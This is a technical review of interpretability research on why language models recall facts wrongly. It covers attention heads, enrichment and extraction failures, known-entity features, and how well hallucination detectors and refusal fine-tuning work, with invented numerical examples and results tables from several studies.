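Subject heads often promote facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject head still raises the score of "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. Traces of this remain in the final ranking for the Colosseum prompt, where the model's top three tokens included "Albania", a country with no connection to the building, and "Rome", which has a connection but isn't a country. "Italy" came first because it got support both as a country and for its connection to the Colosseum.

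This revises the three-step account by Geva and colleagues, in which attention heads extract the attribute that fits the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation, all concerned with countries. One of them attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. In this model, most of the selection seems to happen when the signals are added together.

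The division between head types may be less clear in larger models. In Pythia-6.9B, one relation head raised the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation's words. Earlier attention had already copied facts about the player to those words. When the researchers blocked this copying, the head raised the scores of the same set of sports for every player.

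### When a strong association wins

Chughtai and colleagues studied only facts that the model could recall, but their account suggests how it could fail. Suppose that a fictional watchmaker, Corvell, has its head office in Bern and a famous factory in Geneva. The prompt is "Corvell has its headquarters in the city of", and the components add these invented scores:

| | Bern (right) | Geneva | Oslo | watches |
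|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| MLPs | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Total | 5.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The relation eliminates "watches", the word most strongly linked to the company, because it isn't a city. But it can't eliminate Geneva in the same way. Only the mixed heads respond to "headquarters" in particular, and they favour Bern by 0.5, while the subject heads favour Geneva by 1.6. The difference is

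6.2 − 5.1 = (2.6 − 1.0) + (0.9 − 1.4) = 1.1

so the model gives Geneva about three times the probability of Bern (e^1.1 ≈ 3.0).

This is an extraction failure, because Bern was present at the subject but the other city still scored higher. Every component worked normally, and the subject heads behaved as they would for any question about Corvell. Doubling the output of the relation heads wouldn't help, because it would raise both cities' scores equally. A different wording might help if it made the mixed heads add over 1.6 more to Bern's score than to the other city's.

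Similar arithmetic could explain why GPT-2 answered "Paris" when asked for Toulouse's twin city. When it completed "Israel maintains diplomatic relations with" with "Israel", that answer may have outranked every other country because of its strong link to the subject.

### Heads that move the wrong word

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, traced an error of this kind to a particular head. They examined GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLlama, a small open model. Treating the network as a graph of connected components, they set one connection at a time to zero and removed it permanently if the right answer's probability hardly changed. In GPT-2 medium, the circuits that remained contained less than 10% of the graph, yet they kept the right object among the top ten tokens for 73% of the facts used to build them, compared with 98% for the full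 model.

The circuits contained heads much like those in Pythia. In the circuit for "The official language of France is French", a mover head carried information from "France" to the last position, while a relation head attended to the relation and produced words such as "language". Removing a mover head made other languages, including Italian, English and Spanish, more likely. Removing a relation head made filler words such as "a" and "that" more likely.

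Given the prompt "The official currency of Malaysia is called", the model answered "Malaysian" instead of "Ringgit". Both words had built up in the network before layer 15, where a mover head copied "Malaysian" to the last position. "Ringgit" rose in the ranking again in layers 20 to 22, but not far enough to become the answer. Yao and colleagues conclude that errors occur when a circuit has no effective mover head or when the mover head picks up the wrong information.

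This conclusion rests on a few worked examples, and the mover head may not cause the error even in the Malaysian case. If the same head also copies "Malaysian" when the model correctly names the country's capital, it is a subject head behaving as usual, and the error would come from weak support for "Ringgit" elsewhere. Comparing the head's output on several questions about Malaysia would help settle this. Repeating the search with signals from other prompts in place of zeros would also help, since Geng and colleagues found that zeros can badly distort tests of circuits.

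*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) has since applied knowledge circuits to overshadowing, in which a common association crowds out a rarer one.

### One fact in several wordings

A model that answers one wording of a question correctly and another incorrectly must have encoded the fact, unless the right answer was a lucky guess. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied such cases in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*. They wrote up to four templates for each relation in CounterFact and ran the resulting prompts, more than 30,000 in total, through Llama-2-7B-chat. They counted an answer as correct if the right object appeared in its first ten tokens.

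For example, the model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics". But it completed "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" with a statement that this was not clear from the biographical information provided, although the prompt contained no such information.

Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens and the tuned lens to follow three tokens through the layers, always at the last position of the prompt. They followed the right token under the successful wording, the right token under the failed wording, and the wrong token that the model produced instead. The table gives how often each token ranked high under the logit lens:

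| Token followed | Ranked first | Ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Right token, successful wording | 77.57% | 93.21% |
| Right token, failed wording | 31.28% | 56.71% |
| Wrong token, failed wording | 68.04% | 92.70% |

For each relation, the researchers found which of the layers before the output most often had the token ranked high, then averaged these peak percentages over relations. The figures therefore understate how often a token led in at least one layer. If the right token led at layer 22 in 30% of prompts and at layer 26 in a different 10%, this measure would give 30% rather than 40%.

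The individual curves for failed wordings show two patterns. For Isaac Barrow, the right token's probability stayed low from the first layer to the last, so the later layers apparently never extracted it. In other cases, the probability rose in the middle layers about as high as under the successful wording, then fell before the output.

Jiang and colleagues found that the first pattern was more common, but the second can't be rare. In about three in ten failed prompts, the right token ranked first at the peak layer, but the model still output a different one. In more than half, the right token was in the top five at that layer.

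"Never extracted" describes only the last position, so the vector at "Isaac Barrow" may have contained mathematics the whole time. Many of these errors would count as extraction failures in Yu and colleagues' terms, but some might not, because Jiang and colleagues didn't check the subject with a lens. Some templates also put different words before the name, which could affect enrichment.

### What the late MLPs do

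Jiang and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the last position raised or lowered each token's score. When recall succeeded, attention and the MLPs contributed about equally to the right token's score, especially around layer 20 of 32. When recall failed, the model still extracted some of the right information around layer 20, but MLPs near the end of the model lowered the right token's score more than in successful runs and contributed heavily to the wrong token's score.

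In a second experiment on more than 200 pairs of wordings, the researchers set attention and MLP outputs to zero at different positions. Zeroing the outputs at the subject affected the final answer much less in failed runs than in successful ones. This suggests that the later layers were already making poor use of the subject before the late MLPs acted.

The results from Jiang and colleagues support the first version of Yu and colleagues' paper, which blamed both attention and MLPs in the upper layers for extraction failures. The published version blames attention, but for that version Yu and colleagues measured MLP outputs only at the subject, so they couldn't have detected this suppression.

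The two studies also examined different errors, although both used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. Yu and colleagues compared only capitalised tokens, so every error named something, usually a wrong place or company. Jiang and colleagues also counted irrelevant and uncertain replies, which made up 28% and 19% of the roughly 200 failures they sorted by hand. The other 53% named a wrong entity. Some of the suppression could therefore come from the chat model's training to hedge. Saying that Barrow's field is unclear isn't a factual error in the usual sense, and the MLPs that push a model towards that reply may not be the ones that make it name the wrong city.

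The findings are compatible if attention extracts the right answer too weakly and late MLPs then suppress it enough that it loses. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs also suppress the leading answer when the model recalls a fact correctly. Suppose these MLPs subtract 1.0 from the score of whichever token is ahead. A right answer that leads by 2.5 still wins by 1.5, but one that leads by 0.6 ends up 0.4 behind. The same suppression would then change the model's answer under some wordings of a prompt but not others, and improving extraction would help more than reducing suppression.

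This can't be the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues found stronger suppression in the failed runs. Activation patching between the two wordings could test how much each part matters. If patching the late MLP outputs from the successful run into the failed one corrected the answer, the suppression itself would be a cause. The test would also need to patch the earlier attention outputs and let the late MLPs recompute, since they might suppress an answer only because it reached them weakly.

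### Do wrong answers follow a different curve?

Jiang and colleagues used the tuned lens to track the probability of the model's chosen token across layers. When the token was right, its probability started near zero and rose sharply around layer 20. Wrong tokens often had some probability from the earliest layers and showed no such jump.

They trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, to recognise errors from these curves without being given the right answer. Using both lenses, it was correct 87.9% of the time on Llama-2-7B-chat. The best results on three other models ranged from 82.4% for Pythia-6.9B to 87.8% for Llama-2-13B-chat. These figures are hard to judge without knowing what share of the test answers were wrong. They also split the curves at random, so the same subjects and templates could appear in both the training and test sets.

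Kim, Yoo and Oh found much less difference in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, which covers five models and 11 datasets. On average, the probability of the chosen answer rose sharply at about the same layers and followed nearly the same curve whether or not the answer was correct, though wrong answers ended with a lower probability. Wrong answers also tended to settle slightly later, but this tendency varied widely. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the correlation between being wrong and settling late was 0.48 on a set of science questions and −0.17 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

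Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. One is that all of Kim and colleagues' questions were multiple choice, and the model answered with a letter. The model may pick between Bern and Geneva in one layer and convert the choice to "B" in a later one. If the conversion usually happens at the same depth, right and wrong letters will rise together even when the model arrived at the underlying answers differently.

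Kim and colleagues also calculated probabilities over the answer letters alone. If a late MLP moved probability from all the letters to words like "unclear", their curves wouldn't show it. In contrast, nearly half of the failures Jiang and colleagues sorted were irrelevant or uncertain replies. The probability of the first word in such a reply likely follows a different curve from that of a city's name, so their classifier may partly have learned to recognise these replies.

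The errors also had different causes. Kim and colleagues treated every wrong answer as a sign of uncertainty and didn't separate facts the model had encoded from facts it lacked. Some of their datasets test reading comprehension or logic, where failed recall isn't the main risk. They say future work should account for errors on known facts.

Their result therefore counts against using the shape of the curve as a general sign of error, though it doesn't refute the two patterns in Llama-2. For a fair comparison, researchers could run the reworded CounterFact prompts on newer models and keep only the failures where the answer is a wrong entity.

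### Fine-tuning that disrupts attention to the subject

Further training can make a model fail on facts it could previously recall. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) links this to a loss of attention to the subject's name.

In one experiment, researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, field of study and university. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them to teach it those facts. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about 1,000 of these 2,000 people and tested it on the other 1,000. In further versions, they replaced the fine-tuning questions for one attribute with questions about the remaining 1,000 invented people, whom the model had never encountered.

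When all the fine-tuning questions about birth years were about unfamiliar people, accuracy on the test group's birth years fell to 25.2%, compared with 54.9% after fine-tuning only on familiar people. Accuracy on each of the other three attributes also fell by more than half when all the fine-tuning questions about that attribute were about unfamiliar people. Accuracy on questions about real people and places fell too, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

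Dang and colleagues measured the model's attention to the person's name as it produced the first token of the answer, averaged over layers 12 to 24 of 28. The more unfamiliar facts the fine-tuning data contained, the less attention the name received and the less accurate the model became. The lost attention must have gone to other words in the prompt.

To test whether attention was a cause, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the attention layers' outputs. This prevented much of the loss of accuracy on the affected attribute and on questions about real people and places. But on the questions about real people and places, attention to the name fell even further than without the penalty. Accuracy can therefore be higher even when the name gets less attention, so the amount of attention is an imperfect measure of extraction. The experiment is stronger evidence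 that it matters what the attention heads copy than that it matters how much they attend to the name.

Another experiment suggests that the facts were still in the weights. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on unfamiliar facts about all four attributes, then on familiar ones, which made up the last 20% of the data. The model became almost as accurate as one fine-tuned only on familiar facts, and its attention to names increased. Shuffling the same data worked less well. The familiar facts concerned other people, so they couldn't have taught the model anything about the test group. This points to an extraction failure, although fine-tuning changed every layer and the researchers didn't use a lens to check what the early layers loaded at the name.

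The damage also spread mainly to questions with similar wording. After fine-tuning the model on reasoning questions about unfamiliar people, the researchers tested it on variants of those questions:

| Test question, compared with the fine-tuning question | Shared tokens | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | 100% | 25.57% |
| Same meaning, similar words | 97% | 18.80% |
| Different meaning, similar words | 89% | 16.61% |
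| Same meaning, different words | 62% | 6.65% |
| Different meaning, different words | 52% | 5.90% |

For example, if the fine-tuning question asked whether someone's birth year was odd, a question with similar words but a different meaning would ask whether it was even. Performance suffered more than twice as much on such questions as on complete rewordings of the original. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that a model may recall a fact under one wording but not under another. Most of the experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but Dang and colleagues report that their main findings also held in checks on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

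## Errors about familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and which of them can be detected

A model's wrong answers about unfamiliar subjects are fairly easy to detect from its internal states. When a wrong answer comes from a strong but misleading association with a familiar subject, the internal states look much like those behind a correct answer, and detectors do only a little better than chance. This division, based on whether the answer relied on the subject, overlaps with the one between enrichment and extraction failures, which is based on whether the model's representation of the subject contained the right object.

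### Outward signs of the two failures

Yu and colleagues also looked for differences outside the layers, to check that the two failures weren't just a product of how they had sorted the errors. They compared three measures:

- Association strength is the inner product of the subject's and the object's starting vectors, before any layer has changed them.
- Robustness is the share of noise samples that fail to make the model prefer the right object.
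- Uncertainty is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

The March 2024 figures are for Llama-2 only, and its errors were sorted by patching. The June figures are averages over three models, whose errors were sorted using the logit lens.

| | Enrichment, March | Extraction, March | Enrichment, June | Extraction, June |
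|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with right object | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association with wrong object | 0.85 | 2.03 | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Robustness | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Entropy | 4.39 | 4.17 | 4.54 | 4.76 |

Extraction failures differ from enrichment failures in that the subject is at least twice as strongly associated with both the right and the wrong object. The wrong object has the stronger association in both kinds of failure. In the June figures, its association is 1.7 times the right one's in enrichment failures and 1.4 times in extraction failures. Yu and colleagues emphasise this imbalance when they explain extraction failures, arguing that the model can't overcome its initial preference for the wrong object, but the imbalance is larger in enrichment failures.

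The association figures may also explain the robustness figures, since adding noise to the subject's name would remove a strong bias towards the wrong object. If so, both measures partly reflect that bias.

The March and June versions both state that the model is less certain in enrichment failures. The March entropy figures support this, but the June figures show lower entropy for enrichment failures, which contradicts it. The published version repeats both the sentence and the June table. Yu and colleagues may have swapped two numbers, or the order may really have changed along with the models and the sorting method.

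Entropy is therefore not a dependable sign of either failure. The difference between 4.54 and 4.76 is also small. If Yu and colleagues used natural logarithms, these values correspond to a choice among 94 and 117 equally likely tokens.

Yu and colleagues also don't say how they weighted the three models in the June averages. If they pooled all the errors, GPT-J would account for 52% of the enrichment failures but only 16% of the extraction failures, so a difference between models could look like a difference between the two types of failure. The March figures don't have this problem and show the same pattern for association and robustness, which makes those two results more believable.

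Only someone who already knows the right answer can measure robustness and the association with the right object, so these measures help describe errors but can't be used to detect them.

### Does the answer depend on the subject?

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divide errors differently, by how strongly they depend on what the model has learned about the subject. They call an error an associated hallucination if it depends strongly on what the model has learned, and an unassociated hallucination if it doesn't.

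Cheang and colleagues illustrate associated hallucinations with Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may therefore complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The researchers treat the first answer as correct and the second as a hallucination, but both are wrong. Obama went to university in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago. Their error supports their argument, because it shows how easily a strong association is mistaken for a fact. Their example of an unassociated hallucination is "Portland" as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model has learned little or nothing.

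These are only illustrations. The experiments used 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". Cheang and colleagues gave them to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, and sorted the wrong answers as follows:

1. Record the probabilities P that the model gives each possible next token.
2. Block attention from the subject's tokens, so later positions can't use them, and record the new probabilities Q.
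3. Measure how far apart P and Q are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Call the error associated if the divergence is above the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

With M as the average of P and Q, the divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and about 0.69 (log 2) when they do not overlap. In an invented example, blocking the name cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 5%. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is 0.33. If blocking "Brenda Johnston" cuts the probability of "Portland" from 6% to 5%, the divergence is only about 0.0002, because the model was hardly using the name.

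| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of errors | 16% | 14% |

The threshold is so high that about half of the correct answers would also fall below it if their divergences are spread evenly around their average. Many errors in the unassociated group could therefore still depend on the subject to some extent, so 16% is probably a low estimate of the share of errors that do.

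### What differs inside the model

Cheang and colleagues then disturbed the vectors at the subject and at the last position, layer by layer. In LLaMA, the layers that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors, while unassociated errors changed much less. They call this independent support for their categories, but the test at the subject isn't very independent. Disturbing the subject's vectors can change the answer only through attention from the subject, and they had sorted the errors by blocking that same attention.

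The length of the subject's vector is better evidence, because the sorting did not use it. In LLaMA, the vectors were about as long for associated errors as for correct answers. For unassociated errors they were shorter in nearly all layers, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. The MLP inputs at these subjects were also less aligned with the directions that the MLP weights amplify most. Both results suggest that the model has learned less about these people, though a 5% difference in length is modest.

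Popularity supports this. Cheang and colleagues grouped the people by their average monthly Wikipedia page views, as a rough measure of how often they appear in training text:

| LLaMA-3-8B | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least popular group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors are thus mainly errors about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues argue that they could make up a substantial part of the errors people meet in practice, since users ask more about popular subjects. That seems likely, but even in the most popular group, unassociated errors were more than twice as common. Popularity also remains a useful warning sign overall, because the error rate falls from 95% in the least popular group to 48% in the most popular one. (Larger models have a gap between rare and popular facts too.)

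At the last position, the vectors for all prompts had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 in the early layers. They moved apart as information about each person reached that position. By layer 25, the similarity was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but still about 0.5 among unassociated errors. The vectors for unassociated errors contain little information about the person and mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, so they form a recognisable cluster.

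Unassociated errors also had higher entropy, which resembles what Yu and colleagues wrote about enrichment failures but not what their June table shows. The higher entropy is partly a result of the sorting rule. A confident answer can lose more probability when researchers block the subject, so the rule tends to place confident errors in the associated group.

### Why the two divisions don't match

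It is tempting to equate unassociated errors with enrichment failures and associated errors with extraction failures. Many errors probably do fit that pattern. But Cheang and colleagues never checked whether the right object was present at the subject, and Yu and colleagues' lens rule doesn't check whether the wrong answer depended on the subject. All four combinations are possible:

| | Right object present at the subject | Right object absent |
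|---|---|---|
| **Answer depends on the subject** | The model has loaded both "Honolulu" and "Chicago" for Obama and picks "Chicago" | The model has loaded "Chicago" but never learned where Obama was born |
| **Answer doesn't depend on the subject** | The model has loaded the right object, but the later layers barely attend to the name | The model has loaded almost nothing about Brenda Johnston and guesses |

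In the top right case, the model has loaded plenty of information about the person but not the fact in question, so the error is an enrichment failure for that fact. The bottom left case is an extraction failure that would count as unassociated. Dang and colleagues may have produced such errors when they fine-tuned a model on unfamiliar facts and its attention to people's names decreased.

The shares also differ greatly. Yu and colleagues attributed 78% of Llama-2's errors to extraction, while only 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors were associated. The models and thresholds differ, but the difference in questions may matter more. Many answers in ParaRel are countries or cities, which can rank high at a subject's name even if the model knows nothing specific about the subject. The name of someone's mother is much less likely to rank high without that knowledge. Sorting one set of errors by both methods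 would show how large each of the four groups is.

### Why a model answers without the fact

A language model gives every token a probability, and the probabilities add up to one, so it still produces an output when it has no information about a person's father. The words "The name of the father of … is" make a name likely, and components that respond to the relation raise the probability of names in general, as Chughtai and colleagues found with sports and countries for other relations. If the most probable name has a probability of 3% and every other token has less, a model that always chooses the top token will output that name.

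Declining to answer is also a sequence of tokens, and it must be more probable than a guess for the model to produce it. In ordinary text, people who don't know the name of someone's father seldom begin a sentence that requires it. A model trained only to predict text is therefore unlikely to continue such a sentence with an admission of ignorance. The models that Cheang and colleagues sorted were trained this way. Developers later train chat models to decline some questions, which requires some internal difference between subjects the model can recall facts about and subjects it can't.

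Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models, with similar results in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a(1)·d(1) + a(2)·d(2) + … + b

Each d is a direction, often called a feature, and its weight a is zero for most inputs. Researchers can check which features are active for a given name.

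Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest. For each feature, they compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names. Some features separated the two groups across all four types of subject, and those that did so best were in the middle layers (from about layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma).

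One unknown-subject feature is active for "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while a known-subject feature is active for the real names. The unknown-subject features were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the known-subject features were less active. This makes it less likely that the features only reflect errors in the original labels.

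The unknown-subject feature affects whether the chat model answers. Without intervention, the 2-billion-parameter chat model refused some of 100 questions about unknown subjects. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-subject direction, it refused almost all of them, and also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals became much rarer when the researchers edited the weights so that no component could write in this direction. Adding the known-subject direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

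The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own vectors at those layers, so these experiments show what the feature can do more clearly than how much effect it normally has. Removing the direction is better evidence that the model uses it. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The autoencoders had been trained on the model as it was before chat training, so the distinction between known and unknown subjects already existed, and chat training seems to have connected it to refusal.

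### How unfamiliarity weakens extraction

The same features influence the heads that extract facts. Ferrando and colleagues found two such heads in Gemma 2 2B, in layers 18 and 20, that attended more to the names of known subjects than to those of unknown ones. Adding the unknown-subject direction at a familiar name reduced this attention, and adding the known-subject direction at an unfamiliar name increased it. Random directions served as a control.

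This could explain why Cheang and colleagues saw a weak flow of information in unassociated errors. The early and middle layers register the name as unfamiliar, and the extraction heads then attend to it less. The reduced attention does little harm when the model has loaded no useful information.

A model may barely recognise a subject but still have stored one right fact about it. If the unknown-subject feature is active, the heads may fail to collect that fact. Under Yu and colleagues' rule, this would be an extraction failure, although the cause is how the early layers represented the name. To test this, researchers could take errors where the right object ranks high at the subject, remove the unknown-subject direction there, and see whether the answer improves. Ferrando and colleagues didn't sort errors in this way.

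### Recognising a name while lacking the fact

A model can recognise the name of a subject and still lack the particular fact needed to answer a question about it. Its familiarity with the subject can then do harm.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model declines to answer by default. Features that respond to known subjects, such as Michael Jordan, inhibit this default and let the model answer. A sufficiently familiar name, such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, can activate these features and suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the requested fact.

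Some invented scores show why. Suppose a refusal scores 5 by default, a familiar name lowers that score by 4, and the best available guess scores 3. The model then refuses when the name is unfamiliar, because 5 is higher than 3, and guesses when the name is familiar, because the refusal's score has dropped to 1. Whether the guess is right does not affect either result.

Lindsey and colleagues found this circuit by replacing the model's MLPs with a set of 30 million more interpretable features, tracing how these features influenced one another, and then testing the resulting explanations by suppressing features in the real model. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The circuit therefore shows one way such errors can arise, but not how often they arise that way.

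Haiku refuses by default and familiarity turns the refusal off, whereas in Gemma 2 2B an active signal of unfamiliarity seems to drive refusals, since removing that signal had a large effect and adding a familiarity signal had a small one. In both models, a well-known name can prevent a refusal, which allows the same mistake.

*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post that extends this work beyond English, reports that the model confidently predicts Dubai instead of Paris when asked in Arabic where the Eiffel Tower is. Interventions on the features for recognised subjects still work on this wrong answer, so the model can recognise a subject and still get a fact about it wrong.

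### How well detectors work

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Cheang and colleagues tested five detectors on each kind of error separately. Three of these were simple classifiers, which they trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors and tested on 200 of each. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were:

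| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.63 and 0.92 for the vector at the last position. Asking LLaMA the same question five times and checking whether its answers agreed also worked better for unassociated errors, scoring 0.84 for them but only 0.62 for associated ones, because the model tends to repeat an associated error.

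At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the best detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and wrongly flagged 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

This gap is partly due to how the errors are defined. Associated errors depend on the subject as strongly as a typical correct answer does, so a detector based on attention to the subject was bound to have trouble with them. The result for the last position is more informative because that vector could have contained other signs of error. Its score of 0.69 suggests it contained some, but not many.

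The first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) concluded that internal states encode only how a model recalls and uses knowledge, not whether its answer is true. In July 2026, Cheang and colleagues published a revised version with the weaker claim that internal states "mainly" reflect recall. This claim fits the scores better, and a more complex detector might also find a clearer signal than simple classifiers do.

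A good overall score can hide this weakness. If u is the unassociated share of errors, a detector's overall AUROC is a weighted average of its two separate scores:

AUROC = u · AUROC(unassociated) + (1 − u) · AUROC(associated)

With LLaMA's 84% unassociated errors and the scores for the last position, this gives 0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.89. That looks strong, even though the detector does poorly on errors about the best-known people. (The calculation is approximate, because Cheang and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of error.)

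Most other results don't separate the two kinds. In the March 2024 version of their study, Yu and colleagues built a detector for GPT-2 XL from patching scores. They estimated how much each part of the network had raised the probability of the chosen answer, and trained a classifier to recognise errors from these estimates. It needs no knowledge of the right answer. They compared its accuracy with classifiers built on simpler internal measurements:

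| Dataset | Patching scores | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 70.7% | 69.9% |
| Natural Questions (searches typed into Google) | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 60.8% | 60.1% |

Random guessing scores 50%. Patching scores performed best on all three datasets, but by at most 1.5 percentage points, so they add little to what gradients and activations already provide.

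The design may have discarded the most useful information, which is the layer each score came from. The classifier received 4,800 numbers per answer, which equals three types of component times the 1,600 numbers in each GPT-2 XL vector. Yu and colleagues therefore seem to have combined the scores from all 48 layers, although their theory is based on the difference between early and late layers. The June version has no detector and proposes a repair method instead.

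Later detectors do better. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how concentrated each attention head is while the model writes its answer. For a head that spreads its attention P over T tokens, the measure is

KL(P‖uniform) = log T − H(P)

Here H(P) is the entropy of the attention weights. The measure is zero when the head attends equally to every token and grows as the head focuses on fewer tokens. A classifier trained on these values scored 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA and 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, across three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

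These are AUROC scores, so they aren't directly comparable with Yu and colleagues' percentages. Van Dijk also reports accuracies generally above 80% on TruthfulQA and close to or above 77% on TriviaQA, but these come from newer models and a different mix of right and wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable either. The TruthfulQA sample was also small. For one of the models, an ordinary classifier on hidden states did slightly better on TriviaQA than the attention-based method, at 0.850 against 0.835, so attention isn't clearly the best signal for detecting errors.

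Ferrando and colleagues found that a single feature in a 2-billion-parameter chat model could separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73, before the model had written anything. The feature is also active in news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. This suggests that it represents missing information in general, so it should detect errors about subjects the model doesn't recognise better than confident mistakes about a familiar subject such as Obama. Neither Ferrando and colleagues nor van Dijk report separate scores for the two kinds of error, and Jiang and colleagues don't report them for their classifier based on probability curves.

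### Training a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could teach LLaMA-3-8B to refuse questions it would get wrong. In one experiment, they paired stock refusals with 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, and kept the original answers to 1,000 questions the model had got right. In another, they used 1,000 questions that had produced associated errors instead. They then tested both fine-tuned models on new questions.

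The model trained on unassociated errors refused 82% of new questions that had produced such errors. The model trained on associated errors refused only 33% of new questions that had produced associated errors, and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues' explanation is that unassociated errors cluster together, so the model can learn one pattern that covers most of them, while each associated error reflects a different subject.

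The first model also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. So when the answer depended strongly on the subject, the model was no more likely to refuse questions it had got wrong than questions it had got right.

If these rates held across all 12,293 prompts, the tuned model would answer about 4,800 questions, and the share of its answers that are correct would rise from 29% to 51%. It would also refuse about 1,030 questions that it used to get right. Associated errors would make up 43% of the remaining errors, up from 16%, because refusal training mostly removes the errors that were already easiest to detect.

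## Telling from behaviour whether the model holds the fact

Lenses and patching require a model's weights, which the companies behind most leading models keep private, so researchers have to study these models through questions and answers alone. If a model gets a fact wrong in one setting and right in another, and a lucky guess is unlikely, they conclude that it has encoded the fact. In one such test from early 2026, the strongest models had encoded 95–98% of a set of Wikipedia facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them directly. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers defined encoding and direct recall, but other evidence suggests that many wrong answers concern facts the model holds.

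### The same question under a different prompt

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and five more sampled with some randomness. If none of the six contained the right answer, they labelled the error HK−, a hallucination without knowledge. If all six did, they took this as evidence of knowledge and altered the prompt to try to make the model fail. They labelled any resulting errors HK+, hallucinations despite knowledge. They left out questions for which only one to five of the six answers were right.

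The table shows how often each alteration produced a wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly six times:

| Added to the prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be factual and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request for help in the voice of some character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story, with typos, about a weak student taking a hard test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
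| Three other questions with wrong answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

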